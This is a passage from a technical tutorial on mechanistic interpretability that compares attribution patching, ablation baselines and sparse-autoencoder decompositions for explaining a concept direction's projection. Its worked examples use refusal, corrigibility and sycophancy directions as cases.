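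*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The aim is to avoid unreliable gradients through activation functions and normalisation. For example, GELU, a common activation function, multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. RelP treats $\Phi(z)$ as a constant. At $z = -0.75$, the gradient of GELU is almost zero, so upstream components get almost no credit through that neuron, whereas RelP uses a slope of 0.23. This is the average slope between 0 and $z$, so it is exact only if the patch changes $z$ to 0. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention in their experiments, so E's score would still be 0.12.

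Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the response of later layers rather than to the curve of the patched component's own activation function. In three model families, the curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore add the second-order term

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

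to the predicted change in the metric, where $\delta = c' - c$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's output. If we apply the same correction to $s$ in the saturation example, the clean estimate rises only from 0.12 to 0.74. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives 5.00. Every corrected component needs its own extra backward passes, so this is better suited to a shortlist than to a whole model.

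### Finding the direction that each path reads

Observable Propagation, the method Dunefsky and Cohan used to pull a direction back through chains of heads, studies the gradient as a direction in its own right instead of multiplying it by the difference between two runs. At an MLP layer or other nonlinear function $f$, it replaces the current direction $y$ with

$$\nabla_x \big(y \cdot f(x)\big)\big|_{x = x_0}$$

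The result is the direction that the path reads for activations close to $x_0$. The choice of $x_0$ matters most at MLP layers, because a neuron inactive at $x_0$ contributes little to the direction, even if active on other prompts.

Dunefsky and Cohan give a theorem to justify ignoring normalisation when only the direction matters. For a random direction in $d$ dimensions, differentiating through LayerNorm turns the direction by an expected angle of less than

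$$2 \arccos \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{d-1}}$$

For a random direction, this angle is about 1.8 degrees in 4,096 dimensions. However, a concept direction isn't random with respect to the activations it describes. Normalisation cancels changes in the length of $x$, so its gradient removes the part of $y$ along $x$. If the cosine between $x$ and $y$ is 0.425, this turns the direction by about 25 degrees. Holding the normalisation scale fixed keeps the direct writes additive, but predicting the effect of a patch requires differentiating through the normalisation.

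Dunefsky and Cohan also propose a way to compare two of these directions, $y_1$ and $y_2$. If an activation has a projection of 1 onto $y_1$ and is otherwise random, its expected projection onto $y_2$ is $y_1 \cdot y_2 / \lVert y_1 \rVert^2$.

### Counting the runs

Take a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and prompts of 20 tokens. It has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers, so there are 1,056 × 20 = 21,120 outputs to patch. For one pair of prompts, the methods need:

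| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct writes | 2 (one per prompt) | 0 |
| Exact patching | 21,120, plus the 2 recorded runs | 0 |
| Attribution patching or EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with five midpoints | 7 | 5 |

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so attribution patching takes about as much computation as four forward passes. Exact patching takes roughly 5,000 times as much here. Nanda estimated a factor of 30,000 for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers.

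These ratios overstate the gradient's advantage, because there is no need to patch every component at every position separately. Reading the direction after layer 16 halves the 21,120 runs. Another option is to patch each component at all positions at once, which takes 1,056 runs, and then patch the top 20 at each position separately, which takes another 400. Exact patching of components is therefore feasible for a few prompt pairs. Patching individual connections exactly would take far more runs. If each head's queries, keys and values count as separate receivers, this model has about 1.6 million connections, even without separating token positions.

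### Agreement with exact patching

The published results below measure effects on logits, probabilities or overall prediction error, not on projections onto concept directions. In an early test, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that EAP estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, which the paper takes to mean that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But the slope doesn't show that the estimates were too large overall, because the weak correlation alone could produce it. The slope of an ordinary least-squares line equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.52, a slope of 0.531 means that the estimated and exact effects had nearly equal standard deviations.

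Agreement depends heavily on the type of component. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured the correlation with exact patching on 100 Mary-and-John prompts:

| Model | Attention: gradient | Attention: RelP | MLP: gradient | MLP: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
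| Qwen2 7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP is clearly better than attribution patching for MLP layers and takes no more passes. For attention outputs, the gain is usually small, and in GPT-2 small RelP is slightly worse. Both methods are weak in Qwen2 7B, the largest model in the comparison, so a good result in a small model doesn't guarantee one in a larger model.

Zhang and Wang measured errors for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. Their metric was the log-probability of the correct next token:

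| Model and task | Gradient | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia 410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

A single correction overshot badly in Pythia 410M because the change in activations was too large for a second-order approximation. For factual recall, even five steps barely helped. Those prompts replaced a word with a random token, whereas the Mary-and-John prompts swapped names, and this difference in corruption may be part of the reason.

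Errors of this size can hide an important component. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated names, had the seventh-largest exact effect. Attribution patching underestimated this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so exact patching of only the top 20 heads would have missed it. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th. As Nanda argues, missing an important component is worse than overrating an unimportant one, because exact patching of the top candidates can correct the overrating but can't recover a component that was left out.

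Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use a small number of exact patches to correct estimates for components they don't patch. On a single prompt, most errors tend to have the same sign. They therefore measured a sample of MLP neurons spread evenly over the ranking, added the sample's median error to all the unmeasured estimates, and used the remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using every patch on the largest estimates. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction improves the estimates more than it improves the selection of top neurons. Basing the correction only on components with large estimates, rather than on an evenly spread sample, increased the error in eight of nine settings.

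Errors also recur across prompts of the same task. For factual completion, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% without running any exact patches on the new prompts. But for the Mary-and-John task in Qwen2.5 7B, the same approach raised the error by 52%.

Like gradient approximations, the lookup method in *Every Component Is a Lookup* can substitute for patching and takes less compute. It scores connections from one forward pass, without gradients. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, these scores had within-layer rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 with the damage from cutting a component's connections.

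Attribution patching may well be more accurate for a projection than for a logit, because the direct part is exact at the reading position and the gradient doesn't pass through the layers after the target or the final normalisation. But the error is 98% in the saturation example, where the target is a projection. Patching the top components exactly, along with a sample of the rest, is a worthwhile check before trusting a ranking.

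### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods by the circuits they select, where a circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections. The benchmark replaces everything outside the circuit with values from a corrupted run and measures how much of the full model's logit difference remains. One of its scores, CMD, is the average distance from full recovery over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report these CMD scores on the benchmark's private test set:

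| Task and model | Random | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Mary and John, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG with mixed embeddings beat plain EAP in four of the eleven combinations of task and model, lost in three and tied in four. The score depends little on small circuits, because it averages evenly over sizes from 0% to 100% of the connections. Circuits with under 1% of the connections account for only about 1% of the score.

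EAP-IG outscored EAP in all eleven combinations on CPR, the benchmark's other score, which rewards circuits that favour the correct answer. But CPR can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against that answer, and EAP-IG reached 3.20 in Gemma 2 2B. An explanation of a projection must also include the negative writes, so CMD is more relevant.

Measuring the effect of each connection more accurately doesn't guarantee a better circuit. Exact patching of every connection had a higher CPR than EAP-IG in GPT-2 small (2.30 against 1.85), but a lower CPR on both tasks tested in Qwen 2.5 (1.21 against 1.63, and 0.85 against 1.16). Patching connections one at a time can't show how they act together. Some of the best entries to the shared task instead improved how connections are selected. One filtered out connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the training data.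 It got excellent CMD scores on most tasks, but 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama.

Success on the benchmark also may not transfer to a new task. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models close nested brackets, first tried EAP-type estimates, but the resulting circuits didn't reproduce enough of the model's behaviour, so it went back to exact patching of attention heads. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), the ranking of the methods can also reverse depending on whether the components outside a circuit are replaced with zeros, averages or values from another prompt.

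## Choosing the baseline, and how it changes the ranking

Besides zero and another prompt, researchers use several other baselines, and the choice can put a different component at the top of the ranking.

### The baselines in use

Researchers often call it ablation when they replace a component's output to remove its contribution. The replacement can come from several places:

| Baseline | Replacement for the component's output | Question |
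|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | How much does the component add in total? |
| General-text mean | Its average on ordinary text | How much more than usual does it add here? |
| Contrast-class mean | Its average on the negative prompts | How much more does it add than on a typical prompt without the concept? |
| Matched prompt | Its output on a prompt that differs only in the concept | How does it respond to this one change? |
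| Resampled prompt | Its output on a random prompt from a chosen set | How much depends on its seeing this prompt and not another one? |
| Noise | Its output after random noise has blurred key words | How much depends on those words? |
| Direction removed | Its output in a run with the direction projected out | Which components put the direction into the residual stream? |

Zero needs no extra data, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output on a prompt $p$ into its average and the deviation from that average:

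$$c(p) = \bar c + \delta(p)$$

Replacing a component's output with zero removes both its average and $\delta(p)$, while replacing it with the average removes only $\delta(p)$. A component that writes 2.0 along the direction on every text therefore scores 2.0 with the zero baseline and 0 with the mean baseline.

A general-text mean should come from text that resembles the prompt in everything but the concept. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) replaces head outputs with their averages on natural text and measures how well models predict ordinary web documents, so the averages come from the same kind of text as the test. For a direction read at the last token of a chat prompt, the average should come from that same position in ordinary chats. Otherwise, a component that writes along the direction whenever a reply is about to start will seem to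 respond to the concept.

With a matched prompt, what the researcher changes determines what the scores explain. A component that detects weapons gets credit on "How do I build a bomb?" when the baseline is "How do I paint a shed?", but not when the baseline is "How do I defuse a bomb?", which also mentions a bomb. Mueller and colleagues note in their benchmark that the matched prompt largely defines the task. For example, if it swaps one name for a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* uses two kinds of matched prompt for multiple-choice questions, one that changes the letter of the correct option and one that changes its content.

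For direct writes, matched negative prompts, random draws from those prompts and the mean over them all give the same average score, because dot products and averages are linear. These baselines can differ for indirect effects. Suppose an MLP neuron writes $2\max(0, s)$ along the direction, and an earlier head sets $s$ to 1 on half of the negative prompts and −1 on the other half. Replacing the head's output with its mean gives $s = 0$, a value that occurs on none of these prompts, and the neuron writes nothing. With resampled outputs, the neuron writes 1 on average.

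### The four-component example against three baselines

Suppose that on general text the four components from the earlier example write on average 1.8 (embedding), 1.0 (head A), −1.0 (head B) and 4.2 (MLP M). Subtracting each baseline from the direct writes on the positive prompt gives:

| Component | Against zero | Against general text | Against the negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
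| Head A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Head B | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| MLP M | 4.0 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total | 8.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

M ranks first with the zero baseline and last with the general-text baseline, where its score is negative. This is because it writes a lot along the direction on almost any text, but slightly less than usual on this prompt. Head B is a supporter with the general-text baseline, as it was with the negative prompt, because it normally writes −1.0 and here writes only −0.5.

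The general-text mean also splits the gap between the two prompts:

$$c^+ - c^- = (c^+ - \bar c) + (\bar c - c^-)$$

For head B, the direct writes give 1.5 = 0.5 + 1.0. Two thirds of its contribution comes from how strongly it writes against the direction on the negative prompt, and one third from writing more than usual along the direction on the positive prompt. For M, the split is 0.5 = −0.2 + 0.7, so M counts as a supporter only because it writes less than usual on the negative prompt. This matters for concepts with two active ends, such as sentiment, because a negative review expresses negative sentiment as well as lacking positive sentiment.

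Trying another baseline takes one subtraction per component for direct writes, but total effects require new patched runs because later components respond differently to each replacement.

### Noise compared with replaced words

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways to corrupt a prompt. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of key words, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. The other replaces the words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They then restored clean MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five neighbouring layers at a time, to see which layers brought back the correct fact. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but with replaced words the peak barely stood out and was a half to a fifth as high. In GPT-J, however, replacing words gave the sharper peak for some arithmetic tasks.

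The two methods identified different heads on the Mary-and-John task. With noise on the second "John", head 10 in layer 0 appeared harmful on two of the three metrics, although it helps the model by detecting the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the head's normal behaviour, because its attention to the first "John" largely disappeared.

They found that noise similarly disrupted the name movers. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" kept this pattern but switched the names, as expected, whereas noise spread the attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that direct the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after word replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Noise therefore disrupts the heads' normal behavior as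 well as removing information from the prompt.

The choice of words to corrupt also mattered. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while corrupting "Mary" and the first "John" revealed all three with almost every technique. The name movers copy a name, so they are easier to find when the names change. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words whenever suitable pairs exist, and trying more than one choice of words to replace.

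### One circuit with many scores

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for the Mary-and-John task by replacing every other head's output with its mean over prompts with unrelated names. The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable settings and got some scores above 100% and others below 0%. Replacing outputs with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with means, and replacing single connections gave higher scores than replacing whole heads. Using more prompts to compute the mean also raised the score.

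A tiny transformer shows why no single score can be correct. Its weights come from a program, so the true algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the token positions, which are the same for every input, so replacing its value with the value from another input (resampling) changes nothing. Setting it to zero (zero ablation) breaks the model. Three automatic circuit-finding methods, all based on resampling, had looked imperfect when graded against the connections needed under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues graded them against the connections needed under resampling, and all three were perfect.

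In the Mary-and-John task, zero ablation also identifies the components that make the model expect a name. Replacing a component's output with its mean over prompts with other names preserves that expectation, so it tests only how the model chooses between names. Similarly, the embedding in the four-component example writes 2.0 relative to a zero baseline but 0 relative to the negative prompt.

More recent results also depend on the baseline. In *CircuitKIT*, a circuit found with EAP-IG in Llama-3.2-1B scored 1.00 when the components outside it were set to their values from another prompt, but only 0.35 when they were set to zero. With the same change, a circuit of single neurons found with plain EAP fell from 0.89 to −0.35, so the model now gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient methods that do well with values from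 another prompt do much worse with zeros.

Mueller and colleagues scored connections with EAP and found that matched prompts gave better circuits than means in all eleven combinations of task and model they tried. For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the average distance from full recovery was 0.03 with matched prompts and 0.29 with means. But the benchmark also tests circuits with matched prompts, which favours methods that use them to find circuits. The results are therefore good evidence for using the same baseline to find and test circuits, but weak evidence that matched prompts are better in general.

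The baseline doesn't always matter much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the outputs of the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, the school math benchmark. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, compared with about 6% for five random heads. The effect of an important group can therefore survive a change of baseline, although selecting heads by mean ablation might have produced a different group. In the preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, replacing outputs with means often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the study used zeros and treated large effects only as evidence that the model needs those heads in some way.

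Checking that the code removes the intended head's contribution should come before comparing baselines. The output matrix mixes the results of all heads in a layer, so zeroing a block of entries after that matrix doesn't isolate one head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this mistake with the correct version, which zeroes the head's result before the matrix. The head effects from the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five lists shared no heads.

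### Optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways that replacing a component's output can do damage. The replacement deletes information about the prompt, and it may also insert misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. Only the damage from deletion measures what the component contributed. Spoofing can occur, for example, when a head's output from a prompt about sheds is inserted into a run on a prompt about bombs. Later components then receive contradictory signals and may respond in ways they never do on ordinary text.

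Li and Janson's optimal ablation therefore replaces the output with a constant $a^*$, trained to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the originals. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so any extra damage from zeros, means or randomly resampled outputs must come from spoofing. For the median component on the Mary-and-John task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as means. By this measure, most of the effect that the older methods attribute to a typical component comes from spoofing.

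They also compared how each method ranks components with the ranking from matched prompts:

| Baseline | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 |

Matched prompts are a useful but imperfect standard here. They share most of the original prompt's words, so their outputs still depend on it and may leave in information that the model can use.

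For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise. The largest effect of restoring five attention layers at the last token rose from 20.2% to 42.6%, while the average effect around layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. So noise can also spread credit over layers that may contribute little.

Optimal ablation adds little for direct writes. Suppose we choose $a$ to minimise the average squared change in the projection. If a component has only a direct effect, that change is $v \cdot (c - a)$, and the best constant satisfies

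$$v \cdot a^* = \operatorname{mean}_p \, v \cdot c(p)$$

For direct writes, training a constant for each component gives the mean baseline. If we fit the constant on positive prompts alone, every component's average score on those prompts is zero, however much it writes. If we use equal numbers of positive and negative prompts, each component's average score on the positive ones is half the difference between its average direct writes on the two sets, so the ranking is the same as ranking by that difference. Training a constant for each component is therefore only worth considering for indirect effects.

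### Projecting out the direction

The last baseline in the table changes the run itself instead of the prompt. If $v$ has length one, the corrupted run applies

$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\, v$$

at every layer. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu use this baseline for refusal, and warn that the resulting reconstruction circuit is not necessarily the process that forms the projection from the input.

For example, suppose an early MLP layer E writes a "weapon" feature perpendicular to $v$ at the token "bomb". Head A reads this feature and writes 3.0 along $v$. On the prompt "How do I paint a shed?", E does not write this feature, and A writes 0.5 along $v$.

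| Component | Effect against the shed prompt | Effect against the run without $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| E | 2.5 | 0 |
| A | 2.5 | 3.0 |

If we replace E's output with its output on the shed prompt, A's write falls by 2.5. If we project out $v$ instead, the word "bomb" stays in the prompt, so E writes the same feature in both runs and swapping its outputs changes nothing. A still reads that feature and writes 3.0, which the projection then deletes. A therefore gets credit for the full 3.0, including the 0.5 it would have written anyway.

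The method can still find indirect effects, but only through components that respond to $v$ itself, for example by reading and amplifying it. It therefore misses the earlier steps that detect the weapon. Any component whose output doesn't change when $v$ is removed gets a score of zero, even if the projection would never arise without that component.

Setting the projection to its value on the matched prompt instead of zero corrects A's score to 2.5 but leaves E at 0, because the rest of the residual stream still represents a bomb. E gets credit only if we change the prompt. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu changed the prompt to study sycophancy, connected circuits had to be much larger. Projecting out the direction is better for finding which connections to cut to keep it out of the residual stream.

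### A procedure with two baselines

1. Put the contrast into one sentence, such as "Why is the projection 4.5 higher on requests to build a bomb than on requests to paint a shed?" The sentence should match the prompts, layer and token position in use.
2. Score every component against matched negative prompts.
3. Score every component again against a general-text mean. The mean over the same negative prompts is no use as a second baseline for direct writes, because it gives the same averages.
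4. Trust the ranks and signs that survive both. For total effects, it is enough to repeat the patching for the top 20 or so components from each list of direct writes, plus any earlier components that may act indirectly.

In the four-component example, A ranks first and B second against both baselines, with positive scores in each case. M and the embedding swap places, and M's score changes sign, so the evidence doesn't support calling either a writer of the concept. M's large contribution against the zero baseline still belongs in the table because it accounts for much of the projection's overall level.

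Ranks can also change from one sample of prompts to another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that EAP-IG selects significantly different circuits for different samples from the same distribution. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that changing only the names in the Mary-and-John prompts alters the circuit that plain EAP selects. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that scores in GPT-2 small also vary between prompts with exact patching, so gradient errors are not the only cause. Repeating the comparison on a second sample is therefore worthwhile. If A and B swap places between samples under the same baseline, a swap between baselines is weak evidence that the change of baseline caused it.

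## Splitting the direction into sparse dictionary features

Every method so far treats the concept direction as a single unit. But a difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts, which may include several concepts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) derived an "unsafe" direction for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from dangerous and safe exchanges, then split it into narrower directions. Some of these made the model write about cyberattacks, explosives or human trafficking, while another made it describe the subject as highly illegal. Attributing the whole direction would mix heads that respond to hacking with heads that write disapproval.

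A sparse autoencoder provides a ready-made list of narrower directions. Its encoder gives each dictionary feature $i$ an activation

$$f_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $\sigma$ sets low values to zero, so that only a small fraction of the features are active at once. As in the analysis of attention scores, the residual stream is then a weighted sum of fixed decoder directions $d_i$, plus a bias $b$ and a reconstruction error $\epsilon$:

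$$x = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \epsilon$$

Each feature also has an encoder direction $w_i$, which can serve as the next target when tracing the concept further back.

With such a dictionary, one can decompose either the direction or the projection. Decomposing the direction means writing $v \approx \sum_i c_i d_i$, with coefficients that are the same for every prompt. Decomposing the projection means taking the dot product of $v$ with the sum above, on one prompt:

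$$v \cdot x = \sum_i f_i\, (v \cdot d_i) + v \cdot b + v \cdot \epsilon$$

The two can give very different lists. A feature almost parallel to $v$ contributes nothing to the projection on a prompt where it is inactive, and a feature with a small $v \cdot d_i$ can contribute a lot if it is strongly active.

### Why encoding the direction gives the wrong features

The obvious way to decompose $v$ is to feed it into the encoder as if it were an activation. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explain why this goes wrong. They used pairs of multiple-choice prompts about corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. The prompts in each pair differed only in the answer letter at the end. Averaging the activation differences over 290 pairs gave a corrigibility direction at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B,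 where steering worked best. They encoded this direction with an autoencoder of 16,384 features, then encoded a vector of zeros for comparison. Four features were in the top five for both:

| Feature | Corrigibility direction | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

A zero vector represents no concept, so its feature activations come entirely from the encoder's constant terms. The corrigibility direction supplies only 5.98 of feature 4888's activation of 95.04. Features 4888 and 15603 also ranked first and second for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal.

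The constants dominate partly because the direction is much shorter than an ordinary activation, but lengthening it doesn't help. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along feature 4888's direction whatever the text, and the encoder's bias offsets it. Subtracting one mean from another removes this shared component from $v$, and scaling $v$ can't restore it, so the bias has nothing to offset.

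The encoder also cannot output negative coefficients, which a difference of means should have for any feature that is more active on the negative prompts. Among the features active on either side of the corrigibility pairs, 51.2% were more active on the negative side. Mayne and colleagues found a similar share for all seven behaviours, with negative differences for between 44 and 58 of the 100 features that differed most.

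A missing negative coefficient can also reappear as a positive one for an unrelated feature. Feature 14004 was active on the negative corrigibility prompts, so its coefficient should be negative, but the encoder gave it 0. The encoder instead gave a positive activation to feature 3517, because that feature points in nearly the opposite direction to feature 14004 (cosine −0.82). Feature 3517 was rarely active on either kind of prompt. A reader would conclude that the direction adds feature 3517, when it more plausibly removes feature 14004.

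### Cosine rankings and sparse pursuit

Ranking the decoder directions by their cosine with $v$ avoids the encoder's constants and allows negative values. But as with heads, the cosines are not additive, and similar decoder directions cause the same content to be counted repeatedly. If $v$ equals $d_1$ and $d_2$ has a cosine of 0.9 with $d_1$, the method ranks both features highly, although the second adds nothing to the first.

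Cosine works better for shortlisting features than for making the final choice. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding features that affect refusal. Cosine with the refusal direction worked in Llama 3.1 8B but failed in Gemma 2 2B, probably because it favoured features near the layer that supplied the direction. Attribution patching alone also did poorly because it measured only the effect on the first word of the reply. The best method took the ten features with the highest cosine in each layer and ranked them by attribution patching.

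Sparse pursuit looks for a few decoder directions that together reproduce $v$. One version, orthogonal least squares, adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that leaves the smallest error after all the coefficients are refitted. In the example with $d_1$ and $d_2$, it picks $d_1$ with a coefficient of 1 and stops. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) uses this method to build steering vectors from signed combinations of decoder directions. The paper warns that a useful combination doesn't show that any one feature represents a meaningful concept. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, instead fits all the coefficients at once by gradient descent, rewarding a high cosine with $v$ and penalising the number of features. The number of features needed for a good match shows how well the dictionary covers the concept.

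Pursuit avoids the problem caused by the encoder's constants, but it still has to choose between features that point in nearly opposite directions. Suppose $v$ is exactly −1 times feature 14004's direction. Pursuit finds this answer if it allows negative coefficients. Otherwise, it picks feature 3517 with a coefficient of 0.82, leaving a remainder of length 0.57. When $v$ isn't an exact multiple of one feature's direction, pursuit could pick either feature even with negative coefficients allowed. Mayne and colleagues note that both readings may be equally valid for the vector alone, and that the right one may depend on the activations it is added to. The best way to decide is to check which of the two features is active on real prompts.

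### Encoding both sides before subtracting

Mayne and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a method that avoids both faults: encode the positive and negative activations separately, then subtract. For an unscaled difference of means $\delta$, this gives an exact identity:

$$\delta = \sum_i \big(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-}\big)\, d_i + \big(\bar\epsilon^{\,+} - \bar\epsilon^{\,-}\big)$$

The bars denote averages over the positive and negative prompts. The encoder now receives only ordinary activations, and a feature that is more active on the negative prompts gets a negative coefficient. However, errors from both sets of prompts enter the result. Classifier weights are not a difference between activations, so they still require either pursuit or prior conversion to a pattern.

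This method can give quite different features from the other two. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B can't answer and either refuses or answers wrongly. Kazei trained a probe to separate 147 refusals from 402 wrong answers, then ranked 32,768 features in three ways: by encoding the probe's direction, by decoder cosine, and by the difference in activation between refusals and wrong answers. Only one feature was in the top eight of all three rankings.

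Hiramatsu and colleagues avoid the mismatch between directions and activations by training a new autoencoder on differences between activations. They pair each activation from the positive texts with a similar one from the negative texts and subtract. The autoencoder has only 16 features, about four active at a time, and no decoder bias. Its feature activations still can't be negative, but it can learn a separate direction for a decrease. For example, a direction for medical research texts split into cell signalling, treatments, research findings and diseases.

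To test whether the new directions were more specific, the researchers steered the model with each one and asked a language model to name the most prominent concept in each reply. In seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer, the named concepts varied less between replies than they did with the original direction. Part of this gain came from filtering out less consistent directions beforehand. The split also depends on the training sample, the random starting point and the number of features, with more features giving finer concepts. Each narrower direction is best treated as a new candidate for $v$ and put through the same checks.

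### Decomposing the projection on a prompt

For attribution, decomposing the projection is usually more useful, because it involves only features that are active on the prompt. Take the projections of 8.5 on "How do I build a bomb?" and 4.0 on "How do I paint a shed?". Suppose three features are active on the bomb prompt:

| Term | Activation on bomb prompt | $v \cdot d_i$ | Bomb prompt | Shed prompt | Difference |
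|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "weapon" | 7.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| "asks for instructions" | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| "phrased as a question" | 6.0 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Bias | | | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Error | | | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 8.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

On the bomb prompt, the features contribute 5.3 and the bias 1.9. The remaining 1.3, about 15% of the projection, is unexplained error. "Asks for instructions" has the highest $v \cdot d_i$, so it would rank first by cosine, but it is equally active on both prompts and explains none of the gap between them. The bias also cancels when the two projections are subtracted, but the error does not, and it accounts for 22% of the gap.

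An autoencoder may reconstruct activations well overall and still miss much of one concept, so its reconstruction score can't replace this calculation. For example, an error vector of length 10 contributes 1.3 if its cosine with $v$ is 0.13, and nothing if it is perpendicular to $v$.

### What to do with the error

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) keeps the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as separate items. It applies autoencoders to attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream at each layer, and uses gradients to estimate the effect of every feature and every error on the model's output. Important errors then appear in the circuit next to the important features. Some researchers drop the errors and analyse only the features, which makes the explanation look more complete than it is.

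Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream errors from the circuit severely disrupted a model that had to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Removing only the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2024, the errors in Pythia-70M made up only 1% to 15% of the variance in activations, so even errors this small can be important. Better autoencoders tended to leave less of the total effect in the errors.

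For a projection, the error should have its own row in the table, as in the example. Spreading it over the features in proportion to their contributions would assume that the missing part has the same composition as the part the autoencoder found. If the error is larger than most of the feature contributions, or differs a lot between positive and negative prompts, the list of features is not a good explanation. The components' direct writes are still exact, because they don't depend on the autoencoder.

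### Split, absorbed and correlated features

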